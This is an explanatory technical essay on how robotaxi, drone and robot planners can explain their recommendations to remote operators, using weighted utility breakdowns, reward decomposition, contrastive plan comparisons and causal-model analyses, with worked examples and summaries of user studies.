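The penalty the system assigns to requesting an operator's help should depend on how busy the operators are. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) explains that having fewer operators for remotely driven trucks reduces the operators' idle time but may force trucks to queue. Requests can also be frequent. The robotaxi company Cruise averaged one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco, according to *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024). If one operator served 43 such cars, the ratio in Waymo's fleet, and the cars averaged 10 mph, the operator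 would get a request every 21 to 42 seconds.

Even a good score for each vehicle may not give the right order. Suppose helping a drone takes one minute. Helping drone one is worth 8 points, but only if the operator starts immediately. Helping drone two is worth 10 points in either of the next two minutes. The operator should help drone one and then drone two, for 18 points. Now add drone three, which is in the same situation as drone two. Helping drones two and three gains 20 points, so the operator should skip drone one. Drone two now comes before drone one, although neither has changed.

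*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves that, in a model of software agents sharing one person's attention, no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal. The paper didn't study vehicles, but the drone example shows why the same problem arises there. If the supervisor asks why drone two comes before drone one, the answer has to mention drone three.

A system can learn its estimates from simulations. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a model for a ground robot on 134 simulated missions in tunnel-like environments. The model uses the robot's recent movements and surroundings to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how well it will do after an operator steps in. They report that the robot explored more efficiently and made more progress per request with this method than with a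 rule that requests help whenever the robot has barely moved or explored nothing new for several seconds.

These two predictions help train the model. A separate part of the system estimates the long-term reward of asking for help and of carrying on, and the robot takes the option with the higher estimate. The predictions therefore affect the decision only indirectly, though they seem to be what an operator would want to see. The estimates depend on rewards the researchers chose. A step of unaided progress earns 1 point, and a request followed by a successful intervention earns between 6 and 11. Choosing these rewards is another way of setting weights, and an operator who saw only the two predictions would not know about it.

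### When operators disagree with the model

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) ran user studies of recommendations about how operators should allocate their attention. Participants supervised simulated robots that searched a building for objects. They had eight minutes, gained a point for each object collected, and lost a point for each robot left inside at the end. In the first study, with 16 participants, teams of four to six robots scored best. With eight robots, a participant could have left two outside and done as well as with six, but only three people did so.

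The researchers used data from this study to model how robots fared with and without the operator's attention and how long operators took to switch between robots. They searched for the best order of priorities in each minute, such as whether to send in new robots before helping others pick up objects. With 24 possible orders in each of eight minutes, there were about 110 billion combinations, so they used a search method that tries out combinations and recombines the promising ones. The model predicted that following the best plan it found would raise an eight-robot team's score by nearly three points.

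In a second study, 12 new participants each supervised eight robots using three methods. They chose robots unaided, chose them with the recommended ones highlighted in orange, or pressed a "Next" button and let the software choose. Scores did not differ significantly across the three methods. Participants' unaided choices matched the model's about 50% of the time, and highlighting raised this only to about 60%. Random choices would have matched 30% of the time.

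The model was fragile. A computer upgrade between the studies had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for one of the operator's tasks from 20 seconds to 15 and made the predictions inaccurate. After the researchers corrected for this, the model still overestimated how many objects would be collected when the software chose the robots. The recommendations changed the value of the operator's attention, since participants then spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than in the first study. This was partly because they had to work out the situation of a robot they had not picked.

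Three quarters of the participants did not consider the recommendations ideal or important, and the orange highlighting gave them no reason to think otherwise. One participant ignored it because it was "confusing". For the first minute, the model ranked rerouting robots above sending them in, and Crandall and colleagues write that it isn't clear why this would help. A participant who disagreed could not tell whether the model had found a clever strategy or made a mistake.

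Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models should guide operators rather than dictate to them. The scores do not show that guidance works better, since 12 participants are too few to rule out a useful difference in either direction. The model's errors and the participants' preferences are stronger evidence for guidance. Eight of the 12 liked the highlighting best, and eight liked the automatic choice least, even though it reduced their perceived workload.

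### Three ways past a parked van

Even when the calculation is simple, a total can hide a lot, as an invented example shows. A robotaxi is stuck behind a parked van. It can wait, cross the center line to pass the van, or take another route. The company has three weighted goals: safety (0.6), obeying traffic rules (0.25), and avoiding delay (0.15). Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Action | Safety (0.6) | Rules (0.25) | Delay (0.15) | Total |
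|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.835 |
| Pass over the line | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.850 |
| Reroute | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.847 |

For passing, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.850. The system recommends passing, and the operator has to approve or refuse.

The total doesn't show who chose the weights or why. If the company had given 0.26 to rules and 0.14 to delay, rerouting would score 0.854 and passing 0.848, and the system would recommend rerouting. It would be hard to justify choosing 0.25 over 0.26. The company could also forbid crossing the line, as the Advisor forbids overtaking from the leftmost lane. The system would then rule out passing before scoring the options, however much time passing saved.

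The three decimal places also make the scores look more certain than they are. If the safety of passing is 0.89 instead of 0.90, its total falls to 0.844 and rerouting has the highest total. If the system can only estimate that the safety score is between 0.85 and 0.95, the total for passing is between 0.82 and 0.88, so passing could be the worst or the best of the three actions. An expert who allowed only the scores 0, 0.5 and 1, similar to the Advisor's method, could not express such small differences. Rounding every score in the table to the nearest of those values gives totals of 0.85 for waiting, 0.875 for passing and 0.925 for rerouting.

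Finally, the total of 0.850 does not show how narrow the lead is. Passing scores only 0.015 higher than waiting and 0.003 higher than rerouting. Suppose the delay score falls evenly from 1 for no delay to 0 for a ten-minute delay. The lead over waiting is then worth one minute of delay, and the lead over rerouting 12 seconds. An operator choosing only between passing and waiting therefore has some reason to approve passing. If the operator can also reroute the car, rerouting nearly ties with passing, which is the fastest option but scores worse on both safety and rules.

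## Breaking a recommendation's utility into reasons

The robotaxi behind the parked van scores 0.850 for passing and 0.835 for waiting. To explain the lead of 0.015, the system can calculate how much of it comes from each goal. It takes the score for passing, subtracts the score for waiting, and multiplies the difference by the weight of the goal:

U(a) − U(b) = Σ w(g) × [s(a, g) − s(b, g)]

Here, a is the recommended action, b is the alternative, and s(a, g) is the score of action a on goal g. Each term in the sum is one goal's contribution to the difference in utility.

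| Goal (weight) | Passing instead of waiting | Passing instead of rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (0.6) | −0.030 | −0.012 |
| Rules (0.25) | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Delay (0.15) | +0.120 | +0.090 |
| Total | +0.015 | +0.003 |

Passing is slightly less safe than waiting and breaks a traffic rule, so the system recommends it only because it saves time. An operator can agree or disagree with that reason, but a utility of 0.850 alone gives them little to evaluate.

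The breakdown has to compare two actions. If a display broke down only the score for passing, the parts would be 0.54 for safety, 0.175 for rules and 0.135 for delay. Safety would look like the main reason to pass, although passing is the least safe of the three actions. The safety part is the largest only because safety has the largest weight and all three actions score well on it. A contrastive explanation, which explains why the system recommended one action rather than a specific alternative, leaves out whatever the two actions have in common.

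### How far a weight can move

The breakdown also shows how much the recommendation depends on each weight. Suppose the company lowers the weight on delay from 0.15 and leaves the other two alone. The weights no longer add up to 1, but this doesn't matter because only their ratios affect the ranking. Rerouting scores higher than passing once the weight on delay falls below 0.145, so a cut of little more than 3% changes the recommendation. Waiting doesn't score higher than passing until the weight falls below about 0.131.

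The recommendation depends much less on the weight given to safety than on the weight given to traffic rules. The safety weight would have to rise from 0.6 to 0.75 before rerouting had the same utility as the recommended action, because the two actions are almost equally safe. The rules weight would only have to rise from 0.25 to 0.26. An operator who suspects that the company slightly undervalues safety therefore has no reason to reject the recommendation and reroute, but one who suspects that it slightly undervalues traffic rules might.

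Testing one weight at a time can make a recommendation look more robust than it is. Passing remains the best option if either the weight on rules rises to 0.256 or the weight on delay falls to 0.147, but rerouting is better if both happen. *A natural language generation approach to support understanding and traceability* describes software that writes a report on such changes, both separately and in combination. A robotaxi operator has no time to read such a report, but the people who set the weights could use one to find common situations in which a small change in weight reverses the recommendation.

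### Choosing which reasons to tell

An operator can read three contributions at a glance, but when a planner has fifteen goals, the explanation requires a rule for leaving some out. Researchers in decision analysis, the formal study of decision-making, worked on such rules long before robotaxis existed.

*A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice* (Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan, 1988) describes an early program that explains advice to physicians. The advice is based on decision trees, which set out the possible consequences of each choice, and the program writes an English justification of the choice with the higher expected utility. According to Langlotz and colleagues, the text contains no formulas, probabilities or utility values, and clinicians may find it more persuasive without them. But without any numbers, a vehicle operator can't tell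 how large the recommended choice's lead is. "Passing saves time but is slightly less safe" would describe the van equally well if the lead were 0.3 instead of 0.015.

*Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices* (Klein, 1987) proposed a rule for selecting reasons by size. Klein's users were also operators, but of a large computer. In his example, a file is waiting for a disabled printer, and the computer will crash if its print queue fills up. The operator can print the file on expensive paper, use a slow printer, punch it onto cards or send it back to its owner's disk. The system recommends the disk. If the operator asks "Why?", it compares the disk with the two closest alternatives, as one of the human operators Klein quotes did when justifying his own choice.

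For each rival, the system calculates the contributions and sets aside those that are zero or negative. It then collects the advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages. Compared with expensive printing, the disk loses 0.15 because the owner gets the output later, but gains 0.12 on the cost of materials and 0.08 on the time needed to clear the queue. The first advantage is smaller than 0.15, so the system adds the second and reports both. Compared with the slow printer, the disk loses 0.10 on the owner's waiting time, but gains 0.12 on clearing the queue and 0.05 on the form of the output. The first advantage exceeds 0.10, so the system reports only that one.

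Neither answer to "Why?" mentions the owner's longer wait. Klein treats "Why?" as a request for the reasons in favour and provides a separate command, "Why not?", for the trade-off. If the operator asks why not to use cards, the system reports that the disk is much better on the form of the output (+0.225) and slightly worse on waiting time (−0.05). An operator who has to approve a manoeuvre needs the "Why not?" answer by default, because the manoeuvre's disadvantages could justify refusing it. Klein proposed these methods at the start of his doctoral research and had not yet tested them.

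In 1994, Klein and Shortliffe published a framework for explaining decision-theoretic advice. An experiment from 2000 adapted a measure from Klein's work of that year. Carenini and Moore, in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Argument Conciseness on Argument Effectiveness*, calculate the strength of every reason and keep those that exceed

mean strength + k × standard deviation.

The designer chooses k, and a lower value lets in more reasons. When the system evaluates a single option, the strength of a reason is the goal's weight multiplied by the larger of the option's score and 1 minus that score, so a very low score counts as much as a very high one.

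Thirty people used software to pick their four favourite houses from a set. The system then added a new house designed to suit the preferences each person had stated earlier. Ten people received a concise argument for the new house, with about 10 of 19 possible reasons, ten received a longer one with about 16, and ten received none. Compared with their other choices, people who read the concise argument rated the new house higher than either of the other groups did, and both differences were statistically significant.

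This result favours leaving reasons out, but the experiment measured how persuasive the arguments were. Because the new house was always a good choice, it could not show whether a concise argument helps people reject a bad one. The cut-off can also be dangerous in a vehicle. If a designer applied it to the sizes of the contributions for passing instead of waiting (0.03, 0.075 and 0.12), both a k of −0.3, which gave the concise arguments, and a k of −1, which gave the long ones, would keep delay and rules but leave out safety. The operator would then not learn that passing is less safe than waiting. The designer could prevent this by exempting safety from the cut-off.

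### When the value lies in later steps

The scores for the parked van describe a single choice, but much of an action's value can depend on what the vehicle does afterwards. Engineers often model such problems as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each step earns a reward, a number that measures how well it served the goals. The expected return of an action is the average total reward if the vehicle takes that action now and then follows a given policy. Some systems give later rewards less weight.

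Reward decomposition keeps the expected return separate for each goal. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the two equations behind it:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Q^π(s, a) = Σ Q_c^π(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and R_c is the part of it that belongs to goal c. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the vehicle follows policy π after the action. The second equation follows from the first because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

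The delivery van from the beginning, with its 5% risk of a 20-point hard stop, shows what the separation adds.

| Action now | Policy afterwards | Delay | Hard stops | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | – | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Wait | Wait until the van leaves | −4.00 | 0 | −4.00 |
| Wait one minute | Pass if the van is still there | −1.25 | −0.50 | −1.75 |

The car faces no risk during the minute it waits, but half the time it will then pass anyway, so waiting carries half the expected hard-stop penalty of passing at once. Compared with waiting, passing at once gains 0.75 points on delay and loses 0.5 on hard stops, which leaves it 0.25 points ahead.

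The system must estimate every part of the utility for the same policy. Suppose it estimated the delay part for a car that passes after a minute, and the hard-stop part for a car that never passes. Waiting one minute would then appear to lose 1.25 points for delay and none for hard stops. It would look better than passing at once, although no policy could achieve that result.

In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed two kinds of explanation based on these parts. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them, a reward difference explanation compares two actions on every type of reward, while a minimal sufficient explanation gives only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If sending a drone to a new sector had advantages worth 5, 4 and 1 points and disadvantages worth 4 and 3, the minimal sufficient explanation would contain the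 first two advantages, because their total of 9 exceeds the disadvantages' total of 7.

For the parked van, the disadvantages of passing instead of waiting add up to 0.105. The advantage in delay is 0.12, so delay alone is the minimal sufficient explanation. Klein's "Why?" gives the same answer, since collecting the largest advantages first always produces the smallest set that outweighs the disadvantages. The 2019 method adds the use of long-run values.

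It also shares the weakness of Klein's "Why?". Delay alone is again enough to explain why the car should pass instead of rerouting, because 0.09 exceeds 0.087. An operator who read "because of the delay" in both cases would not know that the lead in the second case is only a fifth of the lead in the first, or that passing has any disadvantages.

In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Khan, Poupart and Black describe a system that explains a recommended action by filling in sentence templates about how often the action is likely to lead to situations that matter. The system looks for the smallest set of statements that proves the action is best, even if everything the explanation leaves out takes its lowest possible value. They applied the method to advising students on courses and to helping people with dementia wash their hands, and evaluated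 the course advice with students.

In the parked van example, this standard would require the explanation to include all three goals. Passing scores only 0.003 more than rerouting, so if the system left out the delay part of passing's score, which is worth 0.135, and assumed the worst about it, passing would no longer be the best action. A close decision therefore gets a fuller explanation than a clear one, which helps an operator who has to decide how carefully to check. However, the operator also has more to read when the system estimates that the choice matters least.

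Explaining every action in a long plan, such as each turn of a drone's route, would give operators more reasons than they want. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) proposes explaining only the actions in critical states, where the choice of action would greatly affect how well the plan works. For the drone, one such state might be the last point from which it can still reach its charger.

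Researchers still use reward decomposition. The 2025 survey lists six groups that combine it with other kinds of explanation, such as a description of the whole policy. But of the surveyed works that explain an action by its expected outcomes, more describe future states (16) than rewards (10). An operator may well find "the car will be in the oncoming lane for eight seconds" easier to check than a safety score.

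### Comparing whole plans

Points are hard to check partly because they have no natural unit. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) avoids points by comparing whole plans in terms people already use. Its example is a robot that delivers packages inside a building, following a plan that minimises a weighted sum of time taken, collisions and intrusions into private areas.

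The explanation gives travel time in minutes and collisions as an expected number. Intrusiveness has no standard unit, so the system counts the places where the robot would be non-intrusive, somewhat intrusive or very intrusive. For each goal, the system searches for an alternative plan that does noticeably better on that goal and as well as possible on the others. It considers only plans that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. If no plan does better on a goal, the system reports that the robot's plan is the best available for that goal.

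The explanation of each alternative follows a template that states what would improve, what would get worse, and that the robot gave the improvement less weight. If each point of the parked van's delay score stands for ten minutes, a similar explanation might read: "Another route would break no traffic rule and be slightly safer, but it would take six minutes longer. The system gave these gains less weight than the delay." An operator can apply their own weights to that trade-off without knowing the company's.

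The designer must decide how much better an alternative has to be before the system shows it. If the threshold is very low, the alternative may differ from the plan by only a few seconds and illustrate nothing, but if it is too high, the search may miss a realistic option. Sukkerd and colleagues allow an alternative to fall short of the threshold at a penalty, and they let designers in each field set the threshold's value.

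An online study tested the explanations with 106 people in the United States and Canada, and excluded seven whose answers showed they had not understood the task. Each participant was given a set of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, to treat as their own preferences. Participants then judged whether each of three plans was the best available at those prices. Half of the scenarios used a plan that was optimal for the participant's prices, and the rest used a plan based on different weights.

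A control group of 49 saw the plan on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw between one and three alternatives with explanations. The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. Sukkerd and colleagues also put this as participants being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates it, because odds are not probabilities. Their published coefficients imply roughly these probabilities for a typical participant and question:

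| Plan | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the participant's preferences | 68% | 89% |
| Does not fit them | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did worse than chance at spotting a plan that didn't suit them, and they were about as confident in their answers about these plans as about the others. Operators who made such mistakes in an operations centre would be over-relying on the AI, approving plans that serve the wrong priorities without feeling particular doubt. Explanations reduced the mistakes considerably and raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

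However, the control group saw no alternatives, so the benefit may have come from seeing the other plans and their costs, regardless of how the explanation was worded. A list of three routes with times and collision figures might have worked equally well. The participants also knew their preferences as exact prices, could use a calculator and had no traffic to watch. The experiment supports showing operators the alternatives, but doesn't measure how much a busy operator would benefit.

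### Where a list of reasons can mislead

The TeleOperator Advisor has separate goals for avoiding collisions, keeping a safe distance and avoiding emergency braking, but these goals overlap. One car that cuts in closely could lower all three scores, and the operator would see three reasons for one danger. Klein's system arranges goals in a hierarchy, so it can report one figure for "user satisfaction" and show the parts on request. A vehicle's display could group the three goals under "conflict with other traffic" in the same way. Grouping makes the explanation clearer but does not correct the recommendation, so if the weights count the same danger three times, the designer has to change them.

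A weighted sum is valid only if the value of each goal doesn't depend on the others. Suppose two drones watch the same stretch of coast. Losing either lowers utility by 10 points, because the other can cover for it, but losing both lowers it by 100. A recommendation that saves both drones is worth 100 points, and there is no single correct way to divide them between the drones. If the system counts drone one first, saving it is worth 90 points and saving drone two adds 10. In the other order, the figures are reversed. The system could instead report 10 points for each drone and another 80 for keeping at least one. That is accurate, but with many interacting goals the list of combinations soon becomes too long to read.

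**The choice of alternative.** Contributions describe a comparison, so a system can make its recommendation look better by comparing it with a poor alternative, such as waiting for the delivery van to leave, however long that takes. A designer can guard against this by fixing in advance which alternative the system must show. The second-best option is the obvious choice when the operator wants to know how close the decision is. Sukkerd and colleagues use one alternative for each goal that the plan could improve, which suits an operator who wants to know what the system gave up. Better still, the operator could name the alternative, because they may be considering one the system has not ranked.

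If the true safety score for passing the parked van could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, its contribution compared with waiting lies between −0.06 and 0, a range four times the size of the total lead. At the lower end, the disadvantages reach 0.135, and delay is no longer a sufficient reason to pass. The system can show the operator the point at which its advice would change. Passing beats waiting if its safety score is above 0.875 and beats rerouting if it is above 0.895. Few operators could judge a safety score directly, so the display would have to translate it into something visible, such as how far down the oncoming lane the car can see.

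According to the 2022 survey, the designer splits the reward before the system starts to learn. A network that learned to drive by imitating people, or from one overall reward, has no separate values for safety and delay to display. Engineers building a new system can train it on separate rewards. For an existing system, they can fit a second model with named goals to its decisions, but the reasons then come from the second model. Those reasons may lack what researchers call faithfulness, meaning they may not describe what produced the recommendation.

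The same problem arises without any learning. The TeleOperator Advisor's advice was chosen by hand-written rules, so a breakdown by its published weights would not be faithful to how the advice was chosen. Even a faithful breakdown takes the scores as given. An operator who wants to know why passing gets 0.90 for safety needs an account of how that score was produced, which a structural causal model can provide.

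### Facts, forecasts and weights

An operator who refuses a recommendation may think the system has a fact wrong, a wrong forecast, or the wrong priorities. In the delivery van example, the system might recommend passing immediately.

| What the operator thinks | Pass at once | Wait one minute, then pass if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the system | −1.50 | −1.75 |
| The van's driver is back at the wheel and will leave within a minute | −1.50 | −1.00 |
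| The risk of a hard stop is 10%, not 5% | −2.50 | −2.25 |
| A hard stop should cost 40 points, not 20 | −2.50 | −2.25 |

Each of the three disagreements is a good reason to wait, but they call for different responses. If the software has missed the driver, the operator can report this and the system can recalculate. The operator can settle a dispute about the forecast with evidence, such as records of how often cars forced a hard stop when passing on similar streets. Cameras and records can't settle whether a hard stop is as bad as 20 minutes of delay or 40.

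The last two rows have the same totals and would also have the same breakdown by goal. In both, passing loses 2 points for hard stops, because doubling the probability of a hard stop has the same effect as doubling the weight. The display therefore has to show the probability and the weight separately.

There is a strong argument for using one set of weights and making the company responsible for it. If each of Waymo's 70 or so agents on duty acted on their own weights, the risk to an oncoming driver would depend on which agent happened to take the request. But a company also needs to find out when its weights are bad, and repeated refusals for the same reason would be useful evidence. Klein intended his system to let users change the weights when a justification failed to convince them. He also varied the weights depending on how full the print queue was. A robotaxi operator who thinks delay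 deserves more weight because an ambulance is waiting behind the car may still agree with the company's usual priorities.

Operators can report such a disagreement only if they notice it, and people are poor at telling whether a recommendation reflects their preferences. Dodeja, Tambwekar and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied this in *Towards the design of user-centric strategy recommendation systems for collaborative Human–AI tasks* (2024), using the board game Risk, in which players conquer territories with armies. Players answered three questions about what they would do in invented situations, and the system used the answers to choose one of eight strategies.

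In an early pilot, three people rated how well two strategies aligned with their own approach, on a scale from 1 to 7. The strategy that matched their answers averaged 6.33, and one that largely reversed it averaged 5.42. Five others saw the two side by side and rated the reversed strategy higher, at 5.5 against 4.45, and those who preferred it could not coherently explain why. These groups were far too small for the averages to mean much, but the results led the researchers to recruit people with experience of strategy games and eventually to ask them to explain their answers before seeing any recommendation. With 15 participants, the matching strategy then scored 5.18 and the reversed one 3.93.

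The main study had 60 new participants with an average age of about 23. Each saw one matching strategy, three similar ones, three diverse ones or all eight. People who thought the recommendations fitted their preferences also found the system more usable and more intelligent. This association could run in either direction, since someone who already likes a system may be more willing to see their own preferences in its advice. Participants rated a single strategy as significantly more usable than three similar ones, but the number and variety of strategies had no significant effect on perceived alignment. Participants never had to play the game with a recommended strategy, so the study doesn't show whether anyone chose better.

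For operators, the pilots matter more than the usability ratings. If a recommendation can seem to fit a person's priorities when it reverses them, an operator's feeling that the system shares their priorities is weak evidence that it does. Dodeja and colleagues warn that designers could exploit perceived alignment to steer people towards choices that don't benefit them. Instead of relying on that feeling, a company could ask its operators in training, before they see any recommendations, how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid one hard stop, and compare their answers with the weight in the software.

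## Finding the causes of a decision inside the decision model

A breakdown by goal shows that the robotaxi should pass the parked van because passing saves time, but it doesn't show which facts this advice depends on. The system might not recommend passing if the oncoming lane were busier or the van's driver were back at the wheel. A causal explanation identifies what would have to be different for the system to recommend something else. Testing how far a weight can move before the ranking changes provides one such explanation. An operator could ask the same question about anything else in the calculation, including the facts behind the safety score of 0.90.

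### Interventions and actual causes

A structural causal model is a set of variables, with equations that determine each variable from others. The modeller takes some variables as given, called the context, and treats the rest as possible causes. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a house fire. The fire needs oxygen, but oxygen is not the explanation people want, so the modeller puts it in the context.

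Suppose a robotaxi behind a van follows this rule:

Wait = oncoming car OR pedestrian

The robotaxi waits if a car is coming the other way or a pedestrian is stepping out in front of the van, and otherwise it passes the van. On one occasion, it waits when there is an oncoming car but no pedestrian. To test whether the car caused the wait, an analyst can make an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value and recalculating everything that depends on it. If the analyst removes the oncoming car from the model, the robotaxi passes, so the car caused the wait.

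An intervention changes whether there is an oncoming car and leaves the number of pedestrians the same. Searching past records for moments with no oncoming car could mix the two effects, because many of those moments might come from late at night, when there are also fewer pedestrians.

The "but for" test fails when both an oncoming car and a pedestrian are present. Removing only one leaves the robotaxi waiting, so by this test neither caused the wait. Nashed and colleagues solve this problem with a definition that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005. It lets the analyst change some other variables, called the witness, before testing the suspected cause. If the analyst first removes the pedestrian as the witness, removing the oncoming car makes the robotaxi pass, so the car counts as a cause. The pedestrian counts as a cause by the same reasoning.

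The definition also requires the decision to stay the same when the witness changes and the suspected cause does not. Without this condition, almost anything would count as a cause. An analyst could remove both the car and the pedestrian as the witness, switch off the robotaxi's cabin light, and call the light a cause because the robotaxi then passes. The condition excludes the light because the robotaxi would also pass with the light on and the road empty.

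An actual cause is a set of variables that meets these conditions when no smaller subset of it does. The oncoming car and the pedestrian each meet them alone, so they are two separate actual causes and the pair is not a third. But an operator who wants to know when the robotaxi can move needs to know that both have to clear. A display that lists two causes should also show whether removing one of them would be enough for the robotaxi to move.

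### Turning the planner's calculation into a causal model

Nashed and Goldman (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, proposed applying these definitions to the calculation that produces a policy. For the delivery van, the method would work like this:

1. Fix the question, such as "Why pass now rather than wait a minute?"
2. Write the planner's calculation as a structural causal model.
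3. Choose which variables could count as causes, and put the others in the context.
4. Intervene on the candidates and recalculate the decision.
5. Rank the causes and put the highest into a sentence.

For a Markov decision process, the calculation in step 2 rests on one equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. V(s) is the value of a state if the vehicle acts as well as possible from then on. Each T, R and V becomes a variable in the causal model, and another set of variables represents the action the planner takes in each state. The published equation for choosing that action omits the immediate reward, presumably by mistake, because a planner that ignored it could choose an action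 that is worse overall.

In this model, the values of later states are among the causes of earlier decisions. For example, the value of being past the van in half a minute helps determine what the planner does now.

Without discounting, passing the delivery van at once has an expected return 0.25 points better than waiting a minute and then passing if necessary. Changing one number at a time shows what that result depends on:

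| Number in the model | Current value | The system would recommend waiting if it were |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hard stop when passing | 5% | above 7.5% |
| Penalty for a hard stop | 20 points | above 30 points |
| Chance that the van leaves within a minute | 50% | above 67% |
| Penalty for a minute of delay | 1 point | below 0.67 points |

The 7.5% figure assumes the risk is the same whether the car passes now or in a minute. If only the risk of passing now rose, 6.25% would be enough to change the recommendation, because the car could wait and pass more safely. The causal model treats these two risks as separate variables unless the designer links them with a rule, so the designer has to decide whether the explanation is about this moment or the street in general.

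### The same decision explained in four ways

Nashed and colleagues sort explanations by the part of the decision process that contains the candidate causes. For facts about the current state, they keep the policy fixed and ask what it would do in a different situation. For rewards and transition probabilities, they keep the situation fixed and let the planner work out a new policy. An explanation can also point to the future states that contribute most to an action's value. For the delivery van, the four might look like this:

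| Candidate causes | Why pass now? | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | The van is parked and the oncoming lane looks clear. | The camera feed |
| Rewards | A hard stop costs 20 points, and the limit is 30. | Whether the priorities are right |
| Transition probabilities | The system puts the risk of a hard stop at 5%, and the limit is 7.5%. | Records of similar streets, and how far the car can see |
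| Future states | The car will probably be past the van in half a minute. | Whether the road beyond the van is free |

Rewards and transition probabilities determine the difference in expected utility, so explanations based on them most directly show an operator what approving a recommendation is worth. They also help the operator tell whether a disagreement is about the system's priorities or its forecasts. The state explanation helps an operator find factual mistakes, and the future-state explanation shows where the expected benefit comes from.

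None of the four shows how large the benefit is. The hard-stop risk could be a cause of the recommendation whether the utility of passing was higher by 0.25 points or by 25, so a display also needs to show the difference in utility.

The same approach works for a supervisor's attention. In the earlier drone example, drone four is at the top of the list when attention cuts its chance of loss to 5%. If attention left that chance above 35%, drone two would be at the top instead. A supervisor who knows that drone four has a damaged motor might well think its chance of loss would stay above 35%.

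Nashed and Goldman illustrate the differences with a simulated robot that goes left at a junction in a grid with hazards, repair points and four goals. When the candidate causes are rewards, the causes are the values of goals 3 and 1. When the candidates are transition probabilities, the causes are the uncertain results of going right and of going left. The analysis of future states identifies the paths to goal 1, although going left is more likely to lead to goal 2.

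In another version, both goals on the left are worth 80 points. Going right leads to a 70-point goal 99% of the time and a 100-point goal 1% of the time. The odds on the left no longer matter because both goals there are worth the same, so the analysis identifies only the odds on the right as a cause. Ignoring the small penalties for moving, going right would be better only if the chance of reaching the 100-point goal were more than a third.

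The analysis can also reveal a badly chosen reward. When the robot received 2 points for each repair, the value of goal 1 stopped being a cause of going left. The robot did not need to reach that goal because it could collect points by repairing itself repeatedly. An engineer who expected to see goal 1 among the causes would have a reason to check the repair reward.

For a neural network that maps camera images directly to actions, only state explanations are practical, because the network has no separate rewards or probabilities that a person could read. But the method doesn't need a utility calculation. The TeleOperator Advisor recommends overtaking when three hand-written conditions hold, and each condition is a cause of the arrow because the arrow would disappear if that condition failed. An explanation citing these conditions would be faithful, unlike a breakdown by the Advisor's published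 weights.

### Ranking the causes

An analysis may find more causes than an operator can read. The simplest way to rank them is by responsibility, which is 1/(1 + the number of variables in the witness). The oncoming car has a responsibility of 1 when it is the only reason to wait, and ½ when a pedestrian is also a reason to wait.

Nashed and Goldman use a finer score from the MeanRESP algorithm. For each candidate, the algorithm starts with an empty witness and then tries larger ones. It skips any witness that changes the decision by itself. For the others, it calculates the share of all the candidate's possible values that would change the decision. It averages that share over the witness settings and divides the average by 1 plus the size of the witness. The 2022 version stops at the smallest witness size that produces a positive score.

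| Situation | Candidate cause | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car only | Oncoming car | 0.5 |
| Oncoming car and pedestrian | Oncoming car | 0.125 |
| Oncoming car and pedestrian | Both together | 0.25 |

The pair scores higher than either member alone, which suits the operator waiting for the road to clear. A designer who showed only actual causes would remove the pair from the list.

These scores depend on how many values the designer gives each variable. A yes-or-no variable can score at most 0.5, because one of its two values is the actual one, while a variable with ten values can score up to 0.9. "Time to collision", split into ten bands, could therefore rank above "pedestrian ahead" partly because it has more values. Nashed and colleagues treat dividing by the number of values as optional, but omitting this step would favour variables with many values even more.

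The choice of definition also affects which causes are ranked highest. Halpern and Pearl published an earlier definition of cause in 2001, and Nashed and colleagues compared its results with those of the later one. For a simulated highway driver, the lists of the seven highest-ranked causes differed by about one cause on average. If a display has room for only two or three causes, the operator may see a different explanation depending on the definition, without being told which one was used.

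### The cost of an exact answer

An exact analysis has to try every relevant combination of variables and values. This is possible in principle if the planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and the designer first divides continuous quantities into a limited number of values. For an open-ended problem, Nashed and colleagues cut off the calculation after a chosen number of actions, which makes the causal model approximate.

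| Method | Worst-case work | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search through the planner's calculation | Includes a term of 2^(2SA), for S states and A actions | All causes |
| Exact MeanRESP | 2^(n/2) × D × (2^(3n/4) + D), for n variables with D combinations of values | All causes, with scores |
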